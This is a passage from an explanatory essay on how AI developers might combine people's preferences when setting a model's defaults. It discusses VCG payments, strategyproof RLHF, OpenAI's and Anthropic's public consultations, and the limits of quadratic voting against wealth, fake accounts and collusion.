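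Sun and colleagues tested the charge with Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. In the other, summarising Reddit posts, one group wanted faithfulness and the other wanted overall quality. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save computing, they trained a model on each reward alone, blended the two in different proportions and chose the best blend. They tried two lies, overstating the group's size and reporting scores that marked down whatever the other group liked. Both lies got the group a model it preferred, but once it had to pay the charge, honesty gave it the best result in every case.

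The first finding is more informative because it shows that simple lies can change a real language model. The second largely follows from the theorem, since the groups were reward models and the payments were simulated. No person had to pay any money or decide whether to lie.

### An auction in which bids do buy influence

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google and the University of Chicago, proposes a scheme that uses payments for the opposite purpose. It describes an auction for a space reserved for commercial content, such as part of a web page or a chatbot's screen. Each advertiser submits a bid and a language model that writes the advertiser's preferred text. The auction builds one text token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). In the simpler of its two versions, the probability of each next token is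 the average of the probabilities from the advertisers' models, weighted by their bids.

For example, an airline bids $3 and a resort bids $1. The airline's model gives "fly" a 60% chance of being the next word, and the resort's model gives it a 20% chance. The joint text then uses "fly" 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of the time. If the resort raises its bid to $3, the figure falls to 40%. An advertiser pays only when its bid changes the word, and it pays the lowest bid that would have made the change.

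Dütting and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of Google's Bard and two fictitious firms, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. The text advertised both firms when Alpha's bid was 75% of the total, but only the resort when it was 25%. When the bidders were two competing hotels, the text advertised one or the other, though it sometimes garbled their names into "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel" when the bids were nearly equal. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends this line of work to images.

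Dütting and colleagues also describe a version for fine-tuning, in which the developer averages the advertisers' reward models, weighted by their bids. Replacing each bid with a group's number of members would give essentially the objective that Sun and colleagues use. Dütting and colleagues note that comparable schemes without money give every participant equal weight, while theirs weights participants by their bids. That is reasonable for an advertising slot, whose purpose is to sell influence. Using the same formula for a shared default would be an almost pure case of money-weighted influence.

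In their auction, Dütting and colleagues also assume that each advertiser reports its model truthfully, because they think it implausible that an advertiser could benefit from misreporting it. Sun and colleagues regard such misreporting as the main problem.

### What the charge assumes

The VCG proof assumes that losing a dollar hurts everyone equally. In the two-group example, the lie raises group 1's charge by 0.96 and brings it a benefit of 0.31. If its members are rich enough to mind the charge less than a third as much as the rule assumes, they gain by lying. A group that minds a dollar half as much as assumed does best by doubling the gap it reports between A and B, from 0.2 to 0.4. A poor group does best by understating its gap to save money. The charge therefore gets people to reveal their willingness to pay, which still depends on their wealth.

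Because preferences are normalised, each member of group 1 can report a gap of at most 1, however rich they are. Wealth can therefore buy the group some influence, but only up to a limit that depends on how many members it has.

That ceiling disappears if the developer can't check group sizes. In theory the charge also deters a group from inventing members, but the proof again assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone who pays. A rich group could report ten times its true membership, pay the charge and gain the extra weight. A company can check its departments against the payroll, but a developer that invites groups of users to sign up online would need some way to verify that each member is a real person who belongs to only one group.

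Collusion is harder to prevent. In the first example, groups 2 and 3 could agree to claim $61 each. B would win by 122 to 60, and it would still have won if either group had stayed away, so neither pays anything. The theorem promises only that no group gains by lying on its own. (Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to collusion.)

Members of a group can also collude by registering separately. If the five members of group 1 do this and all score B at 0, each pays only about 0.04. Their charges total 0.21 instead of 0.99, which is less than the 0.31 they gain. The plan requires some trust, because each member would do slightly better by being honest while the other four lied. Members of a trade association or a political campaign may well trust each other that much.

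The charge also leaves out harm to anyone who does not take part. If a fourth group would lose $30 under A but nobody asks it, B is the better default by $80 to $60, yet A still wins and group 1 pays $50 for $80 of harm. For a model shared by hospital departments, the developer can probably list everyone with a stake, except perhaps the patients. For a public default, the list would miss most free users and everyone who encounters the model inside another company's product without knowing whose it is.

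### Charging annotators

An annotator who only picks the better of two answers can't exaggerate how much better it is, but can still mislead the developer by misreporting several comparisons. Standard preference training in effect ranks answers by how often they beat other answers, so an annotator who wants A to rank above B can mark B below answers that are plainly worse. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their judgments.

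*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting annotators state how strongly they favour each answer, as percentages, and charging them for exaggerating. In the paper's example, one annotator favours the first answer by 60 to 40, and all the others favour the second by 80 to 20. The developer takes the lowest percentage that anyone gives each answer (20 and 40) and rescales them to total 100, so the first answer gets 33%. If the lone annotator claims 87 to 13 instead, the lowest figures become 20 and 13, and the first answer gets about 60%, the result that annotator wanted, however many others disagree.

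This rule is unusually easy to manipulate because it depends only on the lowest figure. Park and colleagues prove that a VCG-style charge makes honest reporting the best strategy under a family of rules. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that a company such as OpenAI could use negative payments. They did not test the charge, and their experiments on summarising Reddit posts tested other parts of the paper.

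A more basic problem with charging hired annotators is that the charge works on people who care enough about the result to pay for it. Someone rating answers for a client they can't name may never use the model, so they would have nothing to gain from changing it and could avoid the charge by agreeing with everyone else. The developer would then get guesses about the majority view instead of the independent judgments it paid for.

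Annotators may also find it hard to put a monetary value on their preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) calculates the payments from simple comparisons instead. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. The paper's case study is a simulated electricity market in which households choose between options for shifting their power use. The method infers the size of a household's cost from how consistently it chooses, and assumes that the planner knows how consistency translates into money. That assumption seems harder to justify for preferences about a chatbot's tone than for preferences about when to run a laundry cycle.

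### Resisting exaggeration without money

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider payments often impractical. Their paper, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looks for training methods that are strategyproof without payments, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. In one of its examples, one annotator cares only about brevity and another only about warmth (these two labels are added here). Answer A offers 0.5 of each, and answer B offers 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. If both annotators report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 against B's 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their reports on warmth cancel out and B wins. The first annotator's result then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

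In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But preventing this entirely can also greatly reduce welfare. With k annotators, any fully strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total welfare, or a fortieth for a team the size of InstructGPT's. The proof uses a classic result about voting, that a rule immune to lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. This bound is also a worst case, so it is a poor guide to how much a developer would typically lose.

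One method leaves annotators with a small incentive to lie because this allows a better result. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature, with some allowance for error. If three annotators give humour weights of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2. If the third claims 100 instead, the median stays at 2, while the average would rise from 4 to about 34. The possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each annotator supplies more comparisons.

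The method assumes that a model can combine the features freely, for example by adding humour without losing accuracy. Its claim to approach the best total also assumes that the median gets close to the average as more annotators join. This second assumption fails if a few people care far more than the rest, because the median does not reflect how far their weights are from everyone else's.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study simpler rules that ignore how strongly people feel. The developer can hold a vote on each question, or draw a person at random each time and answer as that person would. Neither rule gives anyone a reason to lie, because people can only pick a side. They also show that a single model can reproduce the random draw by giving each answer about as often as the share of people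 who prefer it. Ordinary preference training also does this in an ideal case, where annotators choose consistently and the training questions match the ones users ask. Pushing the model towards the top-scoring answer changes those proportions and can bring back the incentive to lie.

The random draw can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group strongly prefers one option and a large majority slightly prefers the other. In the earlier example of 100 users, ninety gain 1 unit each from A and ten gain 12 each from B. The draw gives A 90% of the time, so total welfare averages 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 120 = 93, compared with 120 if the model always gave B.

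Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in real choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The choices about chatbot answers came from 2,387 annotators. The pattern did not generally appear, and the random draw lost only a limited share of the best total. For defaults that resemble these cases, a developer could get honest reports without charging anyone and lose fairly little of that total. The loss would probably be larger for accessibility or medical warnings.

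## What happens when developers ask the public on equal terms?

A developer can give people an equal say more directly by recruiting a cross-section of the public, asking them the same kinds of questions and giving each person's answers the same weight. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this, each with about 1,000 participants. Each group wanted much of what the developer was already aiming for, and the developer kept the final decision.

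### The first experiments

*Alignment Assemblies* describes five of the consultations on AI that the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, organised with governments, companies and other bodies in 2023. Taiwan's digital ministry held one on subjects including copyright, compensation and bias, and planned to build the results into policy within a year. Another helped Creative Commons, which publishes open licences, to decide how to respond when developers train AI on work under those licences. In a third, policymakers from the White House's Summit for Democracy gave their views on how generative AI would affect democracy.

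The fourth, with OpenAI as partner, asked Americans which risks of language models they most wanted measured and reduced. According to a transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, 1,000 people took part using AllOurIdeas. The tool shows people two statements at a time and ranks the statements by how often people choose them. The list was meant to inform tests and release criteria, so it did not directly set any default.

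The fifth, Collective Constitutional AI, went as far as training a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans, selected to be representative, and asked them what principles an AI should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers kept statements that had support across opinion groups, merged duplicates and reworded the remaining statements as principles for constitutional AI. About half of these principles overlapped with the ones Anthropic had written itself.

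Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and a similar one on its own principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the public model performed as well or better, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that it showed less social bias. This is good evidence that a developer can use public principles without making a model worse. It is weaker evidence that the public writes better principles, because the two lists also differed in length and wording, and Anthropic's researchers had edited the public one.

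Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for Claude, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded ten teams across 12 countries to test other methods. VentureBeat reported that many of the teams found that public opinion can shift from one day to the next, and that the difficulty of reaching people across digital and cultural divides can skew results.

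### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the company's largest attempt to compare public preferences with its written rules. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

Participants did not see the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained their choices. OpenAI then gave the Spec to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank those answers according to the Spec.

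On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how far people agree with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the text, so the model might have picked the answers most people like even if the Spec had given little guidance. OpenAI could check this by giving the model an altered Spec and seeing whether agreement falls.

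OpenAI looked for the largest disagreements and drafted changes that might reduce them, using two methods. In the first, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It never put a proposed rule to a vote or asked participants whether the final wording was what they meant.

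One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new version clarified that this includes content for a broad audience on any political topic, including a specific politician or party.

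Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually, but deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (OwnYourAI and LLMBase, 2025) describes no change in which the public persuaded OpenAI to accept something it had opposed.

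OpenAI did not necessarily ignore good arguments. Participants judged single answers, and someone who likes a persuasive letter to one voter may not have considered what happens if a campaign sends a million of them. But the survey gave participants no chance to hear that concern and respond.

### Asking people for reasons

In January 2026 OpenAI published another dataset from the same study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants also rated six criteria for a good answer to each request, from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

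The criteria record disagreements that a ranking would hide. When a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires the model to leave out moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another requires it to include the relevant Islamic context.

OpenAI made two versions of the data. The full version keeps the conflicting criteria, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

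To score an answer with the full version, they add up the criteria it satisfies. Each criterion counts for

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives a criterion more weight when more people rate it, but not in proportion to their number. If 16 people give a prepared criterion an average of 5, it adds 5 × 2 = 10 points. Only the participant who wrote a new criterion could rate it, because nobody else saw it, and a rating of 10 also adds 10 points. One enthusiast can match 16 moderate supporters, even though everyone had the same opportunities in the study.

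Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, who ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs, as one would expect when people disagree.

OpenAI released CoVal as a research tool, with a warning that the criteria reflect participants' views and not its own.

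### Who takes part, and who writes the options

Giving every participant the same weight doesn't settle who may participate. Anthropic asked only Americans about a model that people in other countries would also have used. OpenAI included people from other countries, but Americans were about a third of its sample and are about 4% of the world's population, so they had roughly eight times their proportional representation. The English requirement excluded most of the world's population.

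A developer could instead represent its users, because they encounter the model's defaults most often. That would exclude people whom the model affects indirectly, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it to draft an eviction letter. It would also give a country more say as more of its people adopted the product, and give no say to people who could not afford a computer.

After defining the population, a developer still has to find participants. An open invitation attracts people who already care about AI or have time to spare. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes choosing a panel by sortition, as organisers often do for citizens' assemblies. Sortition is a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble the public. A developer could train on the panel's judgments alone, or keep every rater's judgments and weight them to resemble such a panel. In a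 simple case where women are 30% of raters but half of the population, each woman's judgment would count for about 1.7 and each man's for about 0.7.

Quotas and weights correct only for measured characteristics. If people who distrust AI companies tend to decline the invitation, a panel with the right mix of ages and incomes will still underrepresent them. Both also require demographic information about raters, which creates a privacy risk.

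The answers people compare can influence the result as much as the choice of participants. If all four answers to a patient's question are gentle, ranking them cannot show that the patient wants a blunt one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that language models tend to produce answers too similar to reveal the main ways people's values differ. Prompting the model to make its answers differ greatly improved how well training methods learned people's differing values. The project used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

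OpenAI did something similar by asking a model to imagine different viewpoints before writing the answers, but the company still chose the requests. Anthropic's participants had more control because they could add statements for everyone to vote on, though the researchers chose the opening question and edited the final list.

### How equal counting can override a minority

Suppose 100 people, sixty from one camp and forty from another, vote on two possible rules for how an AI answers political questions. Each person can support either rule, both or neither.

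| | Rule X | Rule Y |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the camp of 60 | 54 (90%) | 39 (65%) |
| Support in the camp of 40 | 8 (20%) | 22 (55%) |
| Total support | 62 | 61 |
| The two shares multiplied | 0.18 | 0.36 |

If each person counts equally, X wins by one vote, although four-fifths of the smaller camp do not support it and a majority of both camps support Y. If the same camps face similar choices about ten defaults, the smaller one could lose all ten. (This can happen even when everyone feels equally strongly, unlike the earlier case of 100 users, in which a few people cared far more than the rest.)

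The last row shows roughly how Polis measures consensus across groups. Polis sorts people into camps by how they vote and multiplies the share of support in each, so a statement needs some support in every camp to score well. Y wins easily on this measure. But the measure protects small camps by giving their members more than an equal voice. One person changes the share by 25 percentage points in a camp of four, compared with about one point in a camp of 96. The result can also depend on how the software draws the camps.

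OpenAI reports that every session held by the Collective Dialogues team, one of the teams it funded, included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. Majority voting produced outcomes that this group strongly disagreed with, so that team and two others designed their processes to find policies with strong support across polarised groups.

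Ordinary preference training can also override minorities, because fine-tuning can enlarge a majority's lead. If people split 60–40 in favour of answer A, and the starting model and strength of fine-tuning are the same as in the earlier sponsor example, the model would give A about 7.6 times as often as B, so the 40% would see their preferred answer only about 12% of the time.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes this kind of problem to fitting one reward model to groups that want different things. In a controlled experiment, separating the groups while learning the reward raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The problem appeared even without noise in the data, so cleaner judgments would not remove it. Separating the groups helps most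 when the developer can give each one a different answer, because a shared default still requires someone to decide how to combine the groups' preferences.

Theorists disagree somewhat about how closely ordinary training follows majorities, because they make different assumptions about the data. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show that if each pair of answers has at most one verdict, the reward model gives the highest score to any answer that beats every other in the recorded comparisons. They see this as a reason RLHF works well in practice, but with one verdict per pair, the "majority" in each comparison is a single annotator. They also show that RLHF fails a fairness condition for subgroups.

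Halpern and colleagues consider a developer who knows what share of the population prefers each answer in every pair. Training then tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, which can protect a minority from an answer it hates but can also make the model bland. Because a reward model has to score all answers with one set of parameters, the best overall fit can even rank an answer below another that every annotator likes less.

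They also explain why asking each person more than one question can help. If each annotator makes a single comparison and the result is 50–50, the developer cannot tell whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two camps strongly disagree. Under some mathematical conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart. OpenAI's survey collected many more, since a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons. But a developer loses this advantage if it pools the comparisons without recording who made them.

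### Choices before and after the vote

Even a perfectly fair vote on a model's principles would cover only one stage of its development. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for "collective control", in which the people a system affects have a say at every stage.

The first decision is whether to build the system. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), which argues for representative, transparent and accountable AI governance, describes a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Neither OpenAI's survey nor Anthropic's constitution covered this question, so participants who opposed building the next model could only influence how it would behave.

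Later choices concern the training data, the labels, the design of the model and what its developer trains it to achieve. People may have views on the consequences of these choices, such as how much energy a model uses or how easily someone can explain its decisions, though Bachmann and colleagues do not expect the public to vote on technical settings. A developer could let the public rule out unacceptable designs and leave engineers to choose among the rest.

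Before development begins, the public could also set minimum standards for release, such as a limit on bias in a system that filters job applications. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median of people's proposed limits, so that a few extreme answers have little effect. They argue that deciding whether the finished system meets the standard may require another collective decision, because test results can be ambiguous.

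Choices after a model's release can undo an earlier public vote on its training. Suppose the public votes for politically balanced answers and the developer trains the model accordingly. Users may still get slanted answers if the model searches the web and relies on a partisan site, as several chatbots did with the Ballot Brief during the 2026 midterms. Bachmann and colleagues therefore want public input on the sources a system consults as well as on its principles.

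Their framework also provides ways to check whether input has any effect. One is to compare the system's answers with and without people's stated preferences, and count how often those people prefer the answers that didn't use their preferences. This is a better test than equal treatment alone, because a developer that ignores everyone treats them all equally. Anthropic's experiment could support a similar comparison, since it produced one model with public principles and one without. Over time, a researcher could also check whether a group that makes up 40% of the public influences about 40% of contested decisions.

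Bachmann and colleagues accept that some people may deserve more weight at some stages because a system affects them more. They want the public to decide those weights too, perhaps through a council that deliberates with expert advice. Someone would still have to choose the council, and the framework does not specify who should count as affected. It identifies decisions that usually receive no public input, but they have not yet tried it on a real system.

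### Knowledge, stakes, cost and power

Critics of equal voice can point out that most people know little about how AI works and may approve behaviour whose risks they cannot see. The survey answers on tailored political content are a plausible example. A developer can partly address this by giving participants time, evidence and access to experts before they decide, as citizens' assemblies do. It can also separate questions of fact from questions of value. An engineer may know better than a member of the public whether a safeguard will work, but the engineer has no special authority on how bluntly a model should speak to a dying patient. The performance of Anthropic's public model did not suffer, which is mildly reassuring, though ordinary benchmarks would not reveal every risk that participants overlooked.

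Another concern is that many participants have little at stake. Most people in a random sample will never need a screen reader, so a vote on accessibility won't affect them and they may give it little thought. OpenAI had to remove criteria such as "+1" and "I like this" from its data. But people with little to gain also have little reason to lie, and we trust jurors partly because they have no stake in the case. A developer could invite extra participants from the groups a default affects most, or ask everyone how much they care about each issue. CoVal collects such ratings, but nothing stops a participant from giving every criterion a 10. Voting with a limited number of credits is meant to solve this problem.

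Consulting the public is inexpensive for a large developer. Paying 1,000 people $20 an hour for two hours would cost $40,000. An assembly of 100 people who met for ten eight-hour days would cost $160,000 at the same rate, plus travel, interpreters and moderators. Repeating the consultation as opinions and products change would be harder. The developer could hold assemblies only for defaults that are difficult to reverse and use short surveys for the rest.

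Participants' lack of power is the most serious weakness of the exercises so far. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that developers have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence about what people want but had no authority over how the developer used it. OpenAI was free to refuse popular changes in 2025 and to replace the whole Spec 14 months later. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses a large set of conversations and ratings known as PRISM, describes developers' power over defaults as a form of unaccountable private sovereignty and calls for regulation as well as public participation. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both developers and national governments.

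Developers can reasonably reply that they answer for the harm their models do and can see risks that a survey would not reveal. A sample of 1,000 people also has no electoral mandate, and nobody can vote it out if it makes a bad decision. These are good reasons for developers to keep a veto over dangerous behaviour, but not over everything. OpenAI could promise in advance to adopt a representative sample's preference on defaults such as how much code to explain, while keeping the final say on political targeting. Where it kept the final say, it could at least publish each popular proposal it refused, with its reasons, and let the same participants respond before the decision became final.

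## Does quadratic voting combine equal voice with strength of feeling?

Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel but, unlike a rating scale, requires them to spend credits to do so. Casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and ten cost 100.

The credits can be real money or an allowance from the organiser. If they are money, quadratic voting is a form of money-weighted influence. If everyone gets an equal allowance, it comes close to equal voice but measures strength of feeling only in a limited sense.

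### Why the price is a square

Suppose a voter gains W dollars if her side wins, and thinks that each vote she casts adds p to its chance of winning. If she casts v votes, her expected gain minus the cost is

pWv − v²

Each extra vote brings her pW and costs her about 2v, so she does best by stopping where the two are equal, at

v = pW / 2

If a voter has $400 at stake and each vote adds one percentage point to her chance of winning, a vote is worth $4 to her. The first vote costs $1, the second another $3 and the third another $5, so she buys two. Someone with $800 at stake buys four. As long as a vote adds the same amount to everyone's chance of winning, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

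Under other pricing rules, the votes people buy aren't proportional to what they have at stake. In *Voting Squared* (2015), the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl give an example with a flat price of $1 a vote. One supporter gains $1,000 from a project and each opponent loses $50. If a vote changes the chance of winning by one percentage point, it is worth $10 to the supporter and 50 cents to an opponent. The supporter buys votes and the opponents buy none, so the project passes even if 100 opponents stand to lose $5,000 between them. If v votes instead cost v³, someone with four times as much at stake would buy only twice as many. As the price gets steeper still, everyone ends up with about one vote, as in an ordinary election.

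Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that, when all voters have the same p, only a quadratic price ensures that the side with the larger total stake always wins. They describe the rule as what Vickrey's charge becomes in a very large population. Quadratic voting is also much simpler to run than the VCG payment, because nobody has to work out what would have happened without each voter.

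Voters do not in fact all share the same p. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, therefore analyse voters who know their own stakes and the distribution of everyone else's. When the two sides are evenly matched, people still buy votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. When one side is well ahead, most people buy so few votes that the total stays about the same however large the population is. One person with an extreme stake could then buy enough votes to overturn the result. The chance that such a person exists is roughly inversely proportional to the population, so the expected welfare loss approaches zero as the population grows.

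This proof covers a single choice between two options, where voters' stakes are independent. For smaller groups, Lalley and Weyl cite simulations in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few per cent of the achievable welfare, while majority rule could lose almost all of it. In laboratory experiments, people's votes were roughly proportional to their stakes, with some noise. Lalley and Weyl still consider using quadratic voting in high-stakes politics speculative and advise trying it on a smaller scale first.

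### Buying votes with money

In Posner and Weyl's main proposal, people buy votes with real money, which the organiser then shares equally among all voters. They illustrate it with 30 people who each believe that a vote adds one percentage point.

| | Stake in the project | Votes | Pays | Gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 10 supporters | gains $1,600 | 8 for | $64 | $28 |
| Each of 10 strong opponents | loses $800 | 4 against | $16 | $28 |
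| Each of 10 mild opponents | loses $400 | 2 against | $4 | $28 |

Majority rule would reject the project by 20 to 10, but quadratic voting would approve it by 80 to 60. The supporters' gains exceed the opponents' losses by $4,000.

Posner and Weyl also apply the rule to Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California in 2008 with 52% of the vote. They suppose that the 8% of voters who made the difference would each have paid $6,000 for the ban, and that about 4% would each have paid $20,000 to stop it. If each vote raised its side's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, members of the first group would buy three votes each, members of the second would buy ten, and the ban would fail. These figures are guesses, and Posner and Weyl accept that the ban would still have passed if gay and lesbian voters had been too few or too poor.

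When votes are bought with money, that last condition is unavoidable, because W is a willingness to pay and so depends on wealth. In the earlier example of 100 users, ninety would pay $1 each for default A, and ten rich users would pay $20 each for default B. Each rich user casts 20 times as many votes as each of the others, and B wins by 200 to 90, just as it would if the developer added up what people would pay. Squaring the cost of votes doesn't reduce the effect of wealth, because it makes votes proportional to willingness to pay.

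Posner and Weyl offer several replies:

- Rich people could not use the system simply to take money from the poor. If a proposal took $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gave $50 to each person in the top 1%, each winner would pay at most $49, for seven votes. The 50 losers for every winner could cast 25 votes by spending 25 cents each.
- Rich people are often on both sides of an issue.
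- A single rich person who wanted to outvote 1,000 people spending $1 each would have to pay over $1 million.
- The rich pay for their influence, and the refund passes some of that money to everyone else.

The first reply is convincing, but it concerns cash, and people value many AI defaults for other reasons. The third applies to a lone billionaire but not to a sizeable rich minority, like the ten users who outvote ninety. The refund is also small. In Posner and Weyl's example, a mild opponent loses $400 and gets back $24 more than they paid, which covers 6% of the loss.

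For readers who reject these arguments, they suggest pricing votes as a share of income or giving everyone the same amount of an artificial currency. By 2018, Lalley and Weyl were basing their account on such "voice credits" and acknowledged that using real money may be unjust where wealth is unequal.

### What equal credits measure

Equal credits that nobody can sell make people choose between issues. Suppose a voter has C credits and cares W_1 about the first issue, W_2 about the second, and so on. If a vote is equally likely to matter on each of n issues, the best number of votes on issue k is

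v_k = √C × W_k / √(W_1² + W_2² + … + W_n²)

For example, a user with 100 credits cares 3 units about how much code a model explains and 4 units about how bluntly it gives medical advice. The user's best choice is to cast 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which use 36 and 64 credits. A user who cares ten times as much about both casts the same votes. The ballot shows how much each person cares about one default relative to another, but not whether one person cares more than another overall. Giving rich and poor users the same number of credits also removes the direct effect of wealth.

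Lalley and Weyl's efficiency claim here also assumes that society has distributed credits fairly, in the sense that the best result is the one with the greatest total value measured in credits. Giving everyone equal credits meets this condition only if society regards a credit as equally valuable in everyone's hands, and that cannot be established mathematically.

Equal credits also limit how much a small group can influence the result. In the other version of the 100-user example, ten people gain 12 units each from default B and ninety gain 1 unit each from A. Suppose the ballot covers ten defaults, everyone has 100 credits, and all 100 people have 1 unit at stake in each of the other nine. The ninety spread their credits evenly and cast about 3.2 votes each for A. The ten cast 9.7 votes each for B. A wins by about 285 to 97, even though B would produce more total welfare.

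The ten come closer to winning than they would with one vote each, when they would lose by 90 to 10. A minority of 25 with the same feelings would win by about 243 to 237. But someone who spends every credit on one default casts only √k times as many votes on it as someone who spreads their credits evenly over k defaults. For ten people to outvote ninety, the ballot would therefore need more than 81 defaults. Lalley and Weyl assume many issues, each of minor importance, but a developer could hardly expect volunteers to study that many.

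### Unequal credits and extra accounts

Some online organisations already sell votes. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members govern a shared project through votes recorded on a blockchain. They often get one vote for each token they hold, so influence is money-weighted and each additional vote costs the same as the first. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues warn in *Inclusive.AI* that this lets wealthy users accumulate tokens and gain excessive voting power.

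Using tokens as quadratic credits reduces the inequality but doesn't remove it. Suppose 20 of 100 people hold 80 of 100 credits, and everyone spends all their credits on one option. Each of the 20 has 4 credits and casts √4 = 2 votes, for a total of 40. Each of the other 80 has 0.25 credits and casts √0.25 = 0.5 votes, also for a total of 40.

| Rule | Share of votes cast by the 20 |
|---|---|
| One vote for each credit | 80% |
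| Quadratic voting | 50% |
| One vote for each person | 20% |

Taking the square root cuts the 20 people's share of voting power from 80% to 50%, which is still above their 20% share of the population. They would need only one ally among the other 80 to win every vote.

Fake accounts can undo even this reduction. If each of the 20 divides 4 credits among 16 accounts, each account holds a quarter of a credit and casts half a vote. Each person now casts 8 votes instead of 2, and together the 20 cast 160 of 200 votes, which is 80% again. This is a particular danger in DAOs, where voters can usually be identified only by a blockchain address. Fake accounts also work when votes are bought with money, since ten votes cost $100 from one account but only $10 in total from ten accounts.

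If every account gets the same free budget, someone who creates a fake account gets a second budget, much as they would get a second vote in an ordinary online poll. Quadratic voting therefore needs the same identity checks as the VCG payment, and these are much easier to carry out with a recruited sample than in a vote open to everyone.

### Collusion

Real people can also pool their influence. Suppose ten friends each have $4,000 at stake, and each vote adds a tenth of a percentage point to their side's chance of winning. Acting alone, each friend buys 2 votes for $4. If they coordinate, they count each vote as worth $4 to every friend, or $40 in total, so each buys 20 votes for $400. The group then casts 200 votes instead of 20.

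*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) estimates that in an electorate the size of California's, between three and seven perfectly coordinated people with extreme stakes could cause serious damage if nobody expected them. By this measure, quadratic voting resists collusion little better than the VCG payment, where two people can be enough.

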